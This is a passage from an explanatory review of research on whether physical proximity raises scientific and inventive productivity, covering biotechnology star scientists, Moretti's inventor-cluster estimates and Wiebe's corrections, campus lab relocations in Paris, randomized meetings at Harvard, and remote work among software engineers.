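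*Commercializing Knowledge*, by Zucker and colleagues, makes a more useful comparison between articles firms wrote with stars and those they wrote with scientists at the 112 American universities that received the most federal research money. It also followed the firms' patents over time. Both kinds of collaboration were associated with more patents and more citations to them, but the association was stronger for stars. Having academic partners therefore can't explain the whole result, though better firms may still have attracted better partners.

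The stars also seem to have done well scientifically. Zucker and Darby report from their 1996 study that stars who held patents and had been affiliated with firms received about nine times as many citations a year as stars with neither. Most of that gap could be due to selection, since firms wanted the best scientists. Comparing the same stars over time is more informative. They published more and received more citations while they had ties to a firm than before or afterwards. Zucker and Darby think commercial income paid for more research, but firms may also have approached stars during unusually good years.

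### Could the firms have made the stars?

Counting stars in 1980 and firms afterwards doesn't fully rule out reverse causation, because Zucker and colleagues identified stars by their output up to 1990. Suppose two scientists are equally productive in 1980. One works in a city where biotechnology firms soon appear and provide money, and she reports 45 sequences by 1990. The other works elsewhere and reports 35. Only the first counts as a star, and she appears in the data as a star who was there before the firms, even though they helped make her one. This is a real possibility, because Zucker and Darby found that stars published more while they had ties to firms.

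Regions that attracted outstanding biologists may also have had other advantages for new firms, such as experienced managers, good patent lawyers or a university that let professors start companies. The regressions control for universities, grants, employment and earnings, but not for every other permanent difference between regions.

The possible omission of failed firms is a smaller problem. Zucker and colleagues began with a directory from April 1990 and used older lists to add firms that had already closed. They found dates of closure or merger for only 52 of the 751 enterprises, which seems low for a new industry, so they may have missed some short-lived firms. If firms far from stars failed sooner, their omission would exaggerate the effect of stars on founding. The table also counts only firms that survived until 1990, so it combines the effects of stars on founding and survival.

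Even if stars caused firms to start nearby, the country may have gained fewer firms overall than the regions with stars did. Zucker and colleagues found that fewer new firms started when there were already more biotechnology firms nationwide, presumably because they competed for the same customers. A firm that starts near a star in San Diego could therefore make another less likely to start in Chicago, much as a department with a star can recruit scientists who would otherwise have gone to another university.

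### Ties over long distances

Firms didn't need to be near all the scientists they worked with. Audretsch and Stephan (1996), in *Company-Scientist Locational Links*, examined 54 biotechnology firms that went public in the early 1990s and their ties to 445 university scientists. About 70% of these ties linked a firm with a scientist in another region. Even among university scientists who founded a firm, 42% worked outside the firm's region.

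These results are compatible with firms clustering around stars. A founder who keeps a university post has reason to put the laboratory nearby, but the firm can recruit advisers from anywhere. Many of the distant scientists may have served on advisory boards, where they could reassure investors or comment on research plans in a few visits a year. Teaching someone an unwritten technique takes more time together than this kind of advising. The sample also leaves out firms that never went public, which may have had fewer distant contacts.

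In Japan, professors at national universities couldn't start firms on the side, so companies sent employees to work in the professors' laboratories. According to Zucker and Darby, these collaborations helped Japanese firms about as much as collaborations with stars helped American firms, but the benefits were much less concentrated near the stars. The employees had to be at the bench to learn, but could then take what they had learned back to a company in another city.

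### Inventors in large clusters

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Enrico Moretti (2021) asked the broader question of whether inventors patent more when many others in their field, stars or not, work in the same city. He used patent data covering 109,846 inventors, which Zucker and Darby had helped to assemble. He found that the ten largest clusters contained 69% of American inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology.

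Moretti estimated that a 1% larger cluster was associated with 0.0676% more patents per inventor, so doubling a cluster's size would mean about 4.8% more. He compared each inventor's patenting over time as their cluster changed, and concluded that the larger clusters had caused the increase.

That conclusion is now in doubt. Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title accepted by the *American Economic Review*, found mistakes in both of Moretti's main tests of causation. Moretti's event study was meant to test whether inventors became more productive after moving to larger clusters, but it didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving. When Wiebe corrected this, the effect disappeared.

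Moretti's other test used an instrumental variable to deal with influences such as local subsidies, which could both enlarge a cluster and increase patenting. The instrument relied on how many inventors in the same field worked for firms in other cities. Moretti's code didn't sort the data by city, so it calculated the instrument incorrectly. After correcting the code, Wiebe again found no clear effect.

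Wiebe concludes that the original correlation may not be causal, which is a weaker claim than saying that clusters have no effect. The corrected event study depends on fewer than 4,000 inventors who moved, and it could easily miss a gain as small as 5%. The correlation remains in Wiebe's corrected sample, though it falls from 0.0676 to 0.0588.

The comment also casts doubt on Moretti's finding that inventors in larger clusters produce better patents. Moretti measured quality by the logarithm of citations per patent. Since zero has no logarithm, he added 0.00001 to the number of citations. This makes going from no citations to one count about 17 times as much as going from one to two. When Wiebe used a Poisson regression instead, doubling cluster size was associated with about 5% fewer citations per patent rather than 8% more.

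Some of that reversal comes from Wiebe's debatable choice to divide a patent's citations among its inventors but count the patent itself as one whole patent. A patent with 10 citations and two inventors therefore scores 5. Inventors in large clusters tend to work in larger teams, which lowers their scores even if their patents are equally good. When Wiebe kept Moretti's way of dividing and changed only the 0.00001 to 1, doubling the cluster was associated with about 1.6% fewer citations, which is barely distinguishable from no change. The safest reading is that quality doesn't clearly rise with cluster size.

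In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe reports that after one of his corrections, the association between cluster size and patenting is much stronger in clusters that are already large. If this association were causal, spreading inventors evenly across cities would reduce the country's patents by about three times as much as Moretti calculated. After adjusting for citations, the loss is close to Moretti's figure. Wiebe began this work for Coefficient Giving, a funder that had relied on Moretti's paper as its main evidence about technology clusters when deciding what housing policy work to support.

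Moretti's study of Rochester, New York, comes closest to a natural experiment, and none of the ten problems that Wiebe lists concerns it. Kodak, the city's dominant technology company, shrank as digital cameras replaced film. Moretti looked at Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography, since digital cameras shouldn't have made their technologies less valuable. Between 1996 and 2007, the city's cluster lost about half its inventors relative to other cities, and patenting by the inventors outside Kodak and photography fell by about a fifth.

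Moretti's general estimate cannot explain a fall that large, because it implies that halving a cluster would reduce patenting by only about 5%. Perhaps losing a dominant company does more harm than losing the same number of scattered inventors. But Kodak was also a customer of other Rochester firms and a large part of the local economy, and those firms may have cut their research when they lost its business. With only one city, it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from having fewer inventors nearby.

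## Does sharing a building change who works together and what they produce?

Laboratories that move into the same building become more likely to write papers together, and their topics slowly grow more alike. It is much less clear whether their research gets better. Most of the evidence comes from events that changed the distance between scientists by metres, rather than from comparisons of whole cities or universities.

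Working a few metres apart could lower search costs, the time and effort it takes to find a suitable collaborator, because neighbours meet in corridors and learn what each other is working on. Being close also makes joint work easier, since people can meet often and explain complicated things in person. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) describes how to tell these benefits apart. If search costs matter most, neighbours should start new projects together and keep collaborating if one of them moves away, because they already know each other. If the main benefit is easier joint work, moving apart should reduce collaboration about as much as moving together increased it.

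### Asbestos in Paris

In 1996 a report on asbestos and cancer led the French government to ban the material from public buildings. The Jussieu campus in Paris, then the home of Université Pierre et Marie Curie, contained a lot of it. From 1997 a separate public body moved the laboratories in five waves over 17 years while workers cleaned the buildings. Christian Catalini traced each laboratory's location year by year and matched the locations to 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. He counted laboratories as neighbours if they shared one of the campus's towers or connecting buildings. The moves turned 383 pairs of laboratories into neighbours and separated 248.

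Universities usually put related laboratories together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of proximity. Before the moves, neighbours on the campus were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than other pairs. During the moves, the public body gave priority to cost and ease of moving, so it began with theorists, who have little equipment. Laboratories often had short notice and little say, and many complained. The gap between neighbours and other pairs shrank to 14%, which suggests that the new layout no longer put likely collaborators side by side.

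The moves weren't truly random, because an influential laboratory could still have lobbied for a particular spot. If laboratories had arranged to sit beside partners they already had in mind, joint work should have started to increase before the move. Catalini found no such increase. He also compared each pair with itself over time:

Y_ijt = γ_ij + δ_t + β₁·Together_ijt + β₂·Apart_ijt + e_ijt

Y_ijt is 1 if laboratories i and j publish together in year t and 0 otherwise. Together becomes 1 when a move makes them neighbours, and Apart becomes 1 when a move separates them. γ_ij and δ_t are pair and year fixed effects, so a pair's lasting influence on campus can't explain the results. Catalini used a version of this model that gives percentage changes for the number of joint papers. The intervals in this table come from his standard errors.

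| Outcome | After becoming neighbours | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publishing together in a year | +1.5 percentage points (0.4 to 2.5) | +1.0 points (−0.7 to 2.8) |
| Number of joint papers | +143% (+40% to +321%) | −36% (−66% to +18%) |

The average pair had only a 0.4% chance of publishing together in a given year, so an increase of 1.5 points is proportionally very large but small in absolute terms. A laboratory with ten new neighbours could expect to publish with one more of them about once every seven years. The increase took at least two years to appear. Among laboratories whose floor Catalini knew, the effect was about twice as large for those that shared a floor as well as a building.

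Separation had no clear effect on joint papers, as we would expect if proximity mainly helps people find each other. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of two-thirds of them. The separated laboratories also tended to be in related fields, because the university had originally grouped them that way, so their researchers could still meet at conferences or while teaching.

New neighbours partly replaced collaborators from other buildings. While a laboratory was away from its original site, the share of its campus collaborators who were neighbours rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share from laboratories in other buildings fell by 3.7 points, as scientists worked more within their own laboratories. Catalini suspects that the moves gave many laboratories worse neighbours than they would have chosen, so a well-planned building might do better.

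### Ninety minutes at Harvard

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomised who met whom. Harvard Medical School was offering $800,000 in small grants for new medical uses of imaging technology, and every application had to include someone who had attended one of three evening events in early 2012. The researchers randomly divided each evening's participants among four rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, participants took turns standing beside a poster of their own idea and walking around to see others' posters.

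Afterwards, all 402 participants received a booklet with everyone's poster and contact details, so those who had shared a room differed from the rest only in having had the chance to meet face to face.

Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28%) applied for a grant together, compared with 33 (about 0.16%) of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same evening but in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues report this as an increase of 75%. That is striking for such a short meeting, especially as these people already worked in the same university system and could look each other up in an online directory.

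However, the result depends on very few people. About 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together anyway, judging by the rate for pairs in different rooms, so the event created only about eight new partnerships. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, but the standard error in their simplest regression implies a wider one, from about −10% to +160%.

The gain came entirely from pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology. Sharing a room roughly tripled their chance of applying together. For pairs in different areas, the chance was about 0.14% whether or not they had shared a room. In Paris, Catalini estimated a larger increase among laboratories with dissimilar topics than among similar ones, but the difference was 1.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.6, so the data don't clearly show which kind of pair gained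 more. He takes the difference as evidence for search costs, since similar laboratories probably knew of each other already.

A follow-up at Harvard suggests that the best partners for a quick application may not be the best in the long run. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) counted the joint papers published between 2013 and 2018 by 306 participants whose electronic badges had recorded their conversations at the event. Sharing a room had no detectable effect on the average pair's joint papers, although the margin of error includes a gain of nearly 70%.

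Lane and colleagues then used the random room assignments as an instrument for whether two people had talked. They estimated that talking led to 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, and about one fewer for pairs in the same area. They suggest that people turn to similar partners when a deadline is four weeks away, but benefit more from complementary ones once they have had time to get to know each other.

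That explanation is reasonable, but the estimates behind it are unreliable. Only 1.9% of pairs had partly overlapping areas, and the interval for their gain runs from −0.2 to 2.6 papers. The same method predicts that two people in the same area who talked would cite each other −2.2 times, which is impossible. Talking to a rival may well discourage collaboration, but probably by less than these estimates imply.

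### Where influence stops

Neither study shows exactly how close people need to be. In *Proximate (Co-)Working* (2024), Maria Roche, Alexander Oettl and Catalini measured distances along the corridors of a large American office building that rents space to start-ups. Oettl had earlier studied the deaths of helpful immunologists.

About 35% of the building's start-ups left each year, and managers filled the empty offices from a waiting list. Technology firms and local firms had priority, so offices weren't assigned at random, but start-ups had little choice over their neighbours. Roche and colleagues checked that start-ups with offices close together weren't unusually similar. They followed 251 start-ups from 2014 to 2017 and recorded when one began to use web software that another already had, such as a tool for tracking errors on a website.

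Start-ups within 20 metres of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to pick up at least one such tool from the other than start-ups farther apart on the same floor. Beyond 20 metres, start-ups on the same floor were no more likely to do so than those on different floors. When Roche and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly invented neighbours, only two runs produced an effect as large.

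Kitchens and other common areas extended the distance over which start-ups influenced each other. According to NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart were over 4 percentage points more likely to adopt each other's tools if the route between them passed through a common area. Without one, there was no increase at that distance.

Start-ups that differed from their neighbours gained the most. Being close raised the chance of adoption by 3.7 percentage points for pairs in different industries with different kinds of customers, versus about 1.4 for pairs that shared an industry or business model. Neighbours were also more likely to arrive together at the building's weekly lunch, which supports the idea that they learned about tools by socialising. But founders chose whether to go and with whom, so the lunch evidence is only a correlation.

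The 20-metre limit may not apply to scientists. A founder can recommend software in two minutes, and choosing software is much simpler than starting a research project. People with a strong reason to talk will probably walk farther than people making small talk.

### Different research

Proximity can change what people work on even if they never write a paper together. The economist Robert Solow expected to make a career in statistics and econometrics, but regular conversations with Paul Samuelson, who had the office next door, drew him towards other parts of economics. Both men later won Nobel Prizes.

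Catalini looked for this kind of influence by comparing the papers that laboratories cited, leaving out any they had written together. After five or more years as neighbours, laboratories were 20% more similar in what they cited. When a move separated neighbours, their citations gradually diverged, although they had been unusually similar just before the move. So research topics seem to depend on continued contact more than partnerships do.

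Convergence may not be good for a field. Neighbours who read the same papers can understand each other more easily, but they may also overlook the same ideas, and an institute whose members all move towards the same topic covers fewer topics overall.

The event at Harvard also seems to have shifted people's research a little. Lane and colleagues counted the subject headings that one member of a pair had used before the event and the other first used afterwards. Sharing a room made no clear difference on average, but among pairs whose earlier work overlapped moderately, talking raised the share of headings that passed between them from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six new headings per scientist, roughly as many as one paper has. Same-room pairs were more likely than others to publish in imaging journals (21% against 6%).

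Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, surveyed scientists about how much the papers they had cited influenced their own work, and compared the answers with how far the scientists were, physically and intellectually, from the authors they cited. People at the same institution influenced one another heavily, especially across fields, according to Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023). James Evans, a co-author of the study, credits chance meetings, which can come from serving on a committee together or having children who play soccer together.

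This is a survey, so it can't show that the shared institution caused the influence. Scientists may remember a friend's paper as more important than it was, and departments may hire people whose work their members already admire. Hiring is a less likely explanation for influence across fields, because a department seldom hires someone to inspire researchers in another field. The survey asked only about cited papers, so it also missed ideas that people picked up in conversation and never credited to a publication.

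### Better research

The strongest sign that proximity improves research is that neighbouring laboratories in Paris wrote a greater number of highly cited papers together. Catalini divided joint papers into four equal groups by citation count, then counted how many papers each pair of laboratories had in each group, using only the years in which the pair published together.

| Joint papers per year | After becoming neighbours | After separation |
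|---|---|---|
| Least-cited quarter | +0.21 (−0.23 to 0.65) | −0.12 (−0.64 to 0.39) |
| Second quarter | −0.07 (−0.48 to 0.34) | −0.22 (−0.65 to 0.21) |
| Third quarter | −0.39 (−0.79 to 0.00) | +0.37 (−0.32 to 1.07) |
| Most-cited quarter | +0.43 (0.10 to 0.75) | −0.34 (−0.66 to −0.02) |

Catalini argues that proximity produces more papers at both extremes of citation. When joint work is easy, people put more effort into good ideas, but they also pursue weak ones that wouldn't have been worth a trip across campus. The table supports the claim about good ideas better than the claim about weak ones, because the increase in the least-cited papers could easily be due to chance. He notes that the weakest projects may never reach a journal, so his data would miss them.

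The gain in highly cited papers also applies mainly to laboratories that were already working together before they became neighbours. The regression compares each pair with itself, so it can measure a change only in pairs that published together both before and after a move. It provides almost no evidence about the quality of partnerships that the moves created. Few laboratories on the campus collaborated at all, so the number of pairs that published together both before and after a move was probably small.

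Average citations barely changed across all papers from the laboratories that moved. These laboratories published more than those still in their original buildings, but Catalini doesn't attribute this to their new neighbours, because the moves also changed their facilities and may have changed the kind of research they did.

At Harvard, reviewers gave similar scores to applications from same-room pairs and other pairs, but with only 19 same-room pairs, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Boudreau and colleagues also note that such events take time away from research, and they draw no conclusion about whether their event made anybody more productive.

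Roche and colleagues found that start-ups whose neighbours were moderately diverse were the most likely to raise early funding or more than $1 million, but this held only for start-ups that went to the lunches. Founders who like meeting people may simply be better at winning over investors.

### Why losing a local colleague did so little harm

When a star scientist died, coauthors at the same institution lost no more output than distant ones, and German scientists who lost local colleagues in 1933 went on publishing much as before. If proximity matters, part of the reason these studies did not detect it may be that they measured total output. The extra joint papers in Paris were so rare, and replaced so much other collaboration, that total output might hardly have changed.

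Another explanation is that proximity matters more for starting a partnership than for keeping one. Everyone in the study of star deaths had already written with the star. If proximity mainly helps people find each other, local coauthors had already received that benefit, so they lost no more than distant coauthors did when the star died.

Catalini tested this directly by studying laboratories that were separated. He found no clear fall in collaboration, which supports the idea that existing partners can keep working together without sharing a building. But his estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large fall, and the decline in highly cited papers suggests that proximity was still helping these partners. Separated laboratories could also telephone each other, whereas a dead star's coauthors could no longer contact the star.

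This explanation fits the German dismissals less well, because the scientists who stayed also lost the chance to form new partnerships with those expelled. But new partnerships take years to produce papers, and the German data end in 1938.

Borjas and Doran suggest that studies disagree because they define peers differently. They tested this with Soviet mathematicians and found clear harm only among those who lost excellent coauthors. On this view, sharing a building helps mainly when it leads neighbours to collaborate.

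Distance could also reconcile the results. The studies of deaths and dismissals counted everyone at an institution or in a department as local, but if influence fades within tens of metres, most of those people were too far apart to influence each other. Roche and colleagues tested how quickly influence fades, but only for start-ups choosing software. Catalini found a larger effect for laboratories on the same floor, which also suggests that influence fades over short distances. To test whether distance explains the results for star deaths or dismissals, economists would need to know whose office was next to whose, which neither study recorded.

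Junior researchers may benefit more than established ones, who already have contacts elsewhere. Boudreau and colleagues came closest to testing this, because some of their participants were postdocs. The effect of sharing a room was 0.15 percentage points larger for pairs with one postdoc than for pairs with none, but the standard error was 0.13, so the difference could be due to chance. Catalini followed laboratories rather than individuals, so he couldn't compare their junior and senior members. The best evidence for a difference is still the German dismissals, which hurt doctoral students much more than professors, but many of those students had lost a supervisor, not just a neighbour.

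## Have the internet and remote work made co-location less valuable?

Easier communication seems to have made co-location less valuable for established researchers, who can now get ideas, comments and coauthors from elsewhere. Beginners still appear to learn more when they sit near experienced colleagues, although the best recent evidence comes from a company rather than from science. Economists disagree about whether the work of teams spread over several cities is still less original than that of teams in one place.

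### When the journals stopped arriving

Scientists depended on distant colleagues long before they had computers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when the First World War cut many of them off from each other. The war split scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500 days. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Germany had sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912, but the organisers invited no Germans in 1920 or 1924.

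Scientists' citations of recent work from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to their citations of recent work from their own country. Most scientists had probably not seen the new work, because Iaria and colleagues found no such drop in citations of papers the enemy had published before the war. Scientists who left out enemy names for political reasons should have stopped citing those papers too.

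Some fields had relied on foreign research much more than others. In simplified form, Iaria and colleagues estimated

Y_ift = β₁·(Outside_f × Post_t) + β₂·(Inside_f × Post_t) + γ_i + δ_t + e_ift

Y is the output of scientist i in year t, and f is a field in one country, such as American biochemistry. Outside is the share of the field's pre-war references that went to top research (the most-cited 1% of papers) from the other camp. Inside is the share that went to top research from foreign countries in the scientist's own camp. Post is 1 after 1914, and γ and δ are scientist and year fixed effects. The coefficients compare scientists who had relied on top research from abroad with those who had relied on top research from home.

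Germany led the world in biochemistry, so American biochemists had much more to lose than American biologists. Biochemists published an estimated 33% fewer papers a year after 1914, relative to biologists, with a margin of error from about 9% to 57%. The loss from foreign countries in the same camp was about half as large and not distinguishable from zero. Scientists who had published more than the median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest, partly because they had been publishing more to begin with.

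The war disrupted science in other ways too. But the result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They also matched the scientists to more than 6,500 obituaries and found that those who relied on foreign research weren't more likely to die. The affected scientists' relative output still hadn't recovered by 1930, which is harder to explain because the German journals were arriving almost as fast as before by 1927. Perhaps people who had missed ten years of results couldn't catch up, or something other than the missing journals caused part of the decline.

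American biochemists still had their local colleagues during these years, but those colleagues evidently couldn't make up for losing access to the best foreign research. If access to distant research matters this much, easier communication should help most in places with few outstanding scientists.

### Email between universities

In the 1980s, American universities began to join BITNET, an early computer network that let researchers exchange email and files. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) examined whether engineers at different universities wrote more papers together once both universities had joined. The study used papers from seven electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991 and covered 270 universities, 225 of which had joined by 1990.

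In the 2006 draft, Agrawal and Goldfarb estimate that collaboration rose by about 40%, from a very low base. Only about one pair of universities in 750 published together in a typical year. Collaboration rose only after both universities in a pair had joined the network, which makes it more likely that the network was responsible. Universities joined in different years and the effect took two or three years to build up, so the standard regression may have underestimated it.

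Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb divided the universities into three equal groups by federal research funding. Collaboration between top and middle universities rose by 133%, but collaboration between top universities didn't clearly increase. Middle universities also published more in total. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network allowed a division of labour, in which a well-funded laboratory ran the experiments and sent the data elsewhere for analysis.

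The increase in collaboration between top and middle universities was several times larger when they were close together, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. This is surprising, because email saves distant partners the most on travel and telephone calls. Engineers in the same city probably had more chances to come up with a joint project, and email then made the project easier to carry out. The network therefore made it less important to work at a top university but more useful to work near one.

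The seven journals printed roughly the same number of papers throughout, so more papers from one university meant fewer from others, and Agrawal and Goldfarb don't claim that engineers as a whole became more productive. Patents are a better test of that because journal space doesn't limit their number. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after their university joined BITNET, mainly in teams that hadn't worked together before. This is some evidence of a net gain, though universities chose when to join and may have done so as their research was expanding.

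### What happened to the elite departments

Working at an elite university made economics and finance professors more productive in the 1970s but not in the 1990s, according to *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?* (Kim, Morse and Zingales, 2009). Kim and colleagues followed everyone who worked in these subjects at any of 25 leading North American universities between 1970 and 2001. Because many of these people moved between universities, the researchers could separate a university's effect on productivity from the individual's. For example, if several professors published more while at Chicago than before or afterwards, the researchers would attribute the difference to Chicago.

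The table shows how many of the 25 universities clearly raised or lowered their professors' output.

| | Raised output, 1970s | Lowered output, 1970s | Raised output, 1990s | Lowered output, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 17 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Finance | 16 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

In the 1970s, an economist who moved from elsewhere to one of the top five universities could expect to publish 60% more, after adjusting for journal quality. By the 1990s this gain had almost disappeared. The benefit of having productive colleagues, which had been clear in the 1970s, had almost disappeared too.

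E. Han Kim, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales attribute the decline in the benefit of location to cheaper communication. Among papers with an author at one of the 25 universities, the share with a coauthor from outside the group rose from about 32% in the early 1970s to 61% in 2004. Salaries rose most at the universities where the benefit of location had fallen most, which makes sense if professors had once accepted lower pay in return for useful colleagues.

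The study's evidence that the benefit faded is stronger than its evidence about the cause. It doesn't compare universities that got the internet early with those that got it late, and the benefit was already shrinking in the 1980s, when few economists could have depended on email. Cheaper flights and telephone calls may have mattered as much. The German dismissals also give reason to doubt that the internet was the cause, because Waldinger found no clear benefit from good local colleagues even in the 1930s.

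Selection may also have changed over time. If elite departments in the 1970s were better at hiring people just before their best work, those people would have seemed to improve on arrival. Kim and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting where each professor would work, but they based the prediction partly on how productive the professor was compared with the existing staff, which is almost certainly related to later output. They had stronger evidence against the idea that famous professors had stopped bothering to publish in journals, because the benefit of being at an elite department faded for assistant and associate professors too.

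Elite universities kept their best people, and the gap in average output between the 25 universities and the others widened. Kim and colleagues conclude that top researchers gather at prestigious places even when this no longer makes them more productive. Anyone who compared only the averages would have wrongly concluded that being in an elite department was becoming more valuable.

In evolutionary biology, by contrast, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2015) found in *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science* that output became less concentrated in top departments but more concentrated in top scientists. Between 1980 and 2000, the top 20% of departments' share of citation-weighted publications fell from about 75% to 60%, while the top 20% of scientists' share rose from 70% to 80%.

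Collaboration at a distance can produce both trends at once. Suppose a star and an ordinary scientist in department A write six papers together, while two scientists in department B each write two papers alone. If every author gets full credit for each paper, A has 12 of the 16 credits (75%), and the star alone has 6 (38%). The star then writes six more papers with someone in B. A's share falls to 18 of 28 (64%), but the star's rises to 12 of 28 (43%).

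According to Inside Higher Ed, the average gap in rank between biology coauthors' departments grew from about 30 places in 1980 to 55 in 2005. Better communication is only one possible reason. *Comments on "Collaboration, Stars and the Changing Organization of Science"*, a response to the study, also mentions the growing burden of knowledge. Scientists must learn more than they used to before they can contribute, so they specialise and need partners with other skills.

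If stars can work together from a distance, spreading them across departments disrupts their collaboration less than it once did. Spreading them out would also bring more departments the good recruits that a star seems to attract.

### Are distant teams less original?

Distant partners may write more papers together without having better ideas. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications and found that teams spread over several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place, regardless of field, period or team size. Katherine Wright of *Physics Magazine* puts the gap at 6% for papers and 12% for patents when team members were more than 600 km apart.

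A disruptive paper, in this sense, is one that later researchers cite instead of the work it was based on. The usual measure is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. D runs from −1 to 1. If *a* is 10, *b* is 5 and *c* is 15, D is 5/30, or about 0.17.

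A paper's score depends on what its authors cite as well as what they discovered. Suppose they add one famous article to their reference list. Four of the ten papers in group *a* also cite that article, so they move to group *b*, and another 30 papers that cite it join group *c*. D becomes (6 − 9)/60 = −0.05. One added reference has made the same discovery count as slightly less disruptive than average work. If people from several cities know more of the literature between them and cite more of it, their papers will score lower even when their ideas are just as new. Errors in the data can also raise the score. A paper whose reference list is missing from the database gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it.

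A paper can also be valuable without being disruptive. An experiment that confirms an important theory may be extremely useful, but people who cite it will usually cite the theory as well, which lowers the experiment's disruption score.

Lin and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on this score. They looked at who did what within each team and found that distant members were less likely to share in conceptual work, such as coming up with the idea, and more likely to do technical tasks. We would expect this if new ideas come out of long, unplanned conversations. But it could also mean that people look for a distant partner when they already have an idea and need somebody to run the analysis.

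Teams choose whether to work at a distance, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if the same people had shared a building. Many scientists also have to choose between a distant collaborator and a less suitable local one. A biologist whose ideal partner lives 1,000 km away might still do better work remotely with that partner than with somebody less suitable down the hall.

The gap may also have closed. *Disrupting science*, a VoxEU column by Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, reports that distance between collaborators reduced the chance of a breakthrough for most of the period from 1961 to 2020, but that the effect reversed after 2010. They attribute the change to better collaboration tools. The column draws on a working paper with the same title by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022). In a University of Oxford press release, *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific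 breakthroughs more likely*, Frey compares these tools to steam and electricity, which also took a long time to raise productivity because people had to learn to use them.

Frey is an author of both studies, but their findings differ for recent years. The later one, with Lin and Wu, found that remote teams produced fewer breakthroughs in every period. Both found this for the years before 2010, so that result deserves more confidence than either study's account of the years since. The evidence that better tools helped remote teams also rests only on timing, and much else in science changed after 2010.

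### Software engineers sent home

The most detailed evidence on remote work and learning comes from an online retailer. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) studied the retailer's software engineers from 2019 to 2024. On average, the engineers were 29 years old and had been at the firm for only 1.4 years. Colleagues had to review each engineer's code before it went live and left written comments, which the researchers could count.

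Emanuel and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare teams at the firm's headquarters that sat together in one building before the pandemic with teams that were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team was split often depended on whether there was a free desk nearby when somebody new joined. When everybody went home in 2020, the teams that had sat together lost much more contact than those that were already split.

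While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat together received 24% more comments on each piece of code than engineers on divided teams. When the offices closed, they lost 1.47 comments relative to that group, or about 18%. The whole loss was in comments from teammates. Comments from engineers on other teams didn't change, which makes it unlikely that the two groups had just been working on different kinds of projects. Teammates wrote fewer comments when apart, even though comments were written online in both periods and could have replaced some of what they used to say aloud.

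| Group | Comments lost per piece of code |
|---|---|
| All engineers | 1.47 |
| New to the firm | 2.03 |
| Younger engineers | 2.47 |
| Women | 3.71 |
| Men | 1.01 |

Engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm had no detectable loss. Women lost more, partly because they asked fewer people for feedback once they worked remotely.

Engineers whose teams were split by the ten-minute walk received no more feedback than those with teammates in other states. Two teammates in the same building exchanged 14.5% fewer comments if even one other teammate worked in the other building, probably because most teams held their daily meeting by video if anybody couldn't attend in person.

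The extra feedback seems to have made people better at their jobs. In 2023 the firm told engineers to come in three days a week. Those whose teammates were based at the same site then became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those with distant teammates. Such bugs affected only 3.5% of changes. The improvement is surprisingly large, because on an average day engineers with teammates at the same site shared the office with only 27% of them, compared with 13% for engineers with distant teammates, and the true effect may be smaller.

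Some evidence also suggests that the skills lasted. When everyone was working from home, engineers who had previously sat with their teams wrote code with fewer bugs, and the difference was larger for those who had sat together longer. But this comparison is between different engineers, and the teams that sat together may already have had better ones.

These gains came with lower output from senior engineers. Before the closures, those who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams. Engineers at the firm typically wrote about two a month in the main code base. Most of that gap disappeared when everyone worked from home, then returned after the three-day rule. When Emanuel and colleagues presented their results at the firm, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had suspected that she got more done at home only because she was giving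 junior colleagues less help.

A manager who looked only at this month's output would therefore conclude that remote work had succeeded. The firm also lost some of the benefits of training, because almost a quarter of the engineers who had sat with their teams had left for better jobs by the end of the closures, compared with a sixth of those on split teams.

These are engineers in a company, not scientists. A piece of code takes days or weeks, someone has to review it, and bugs show up quickly. A doctoral student may work for a year before anyone can tell whether the idea was good. Nearby colleagues could be more valuable to scientists than to engineers, since they can spot a mistake months before a draft exists, or less valuable, since few of them will know the topic well enough to help.

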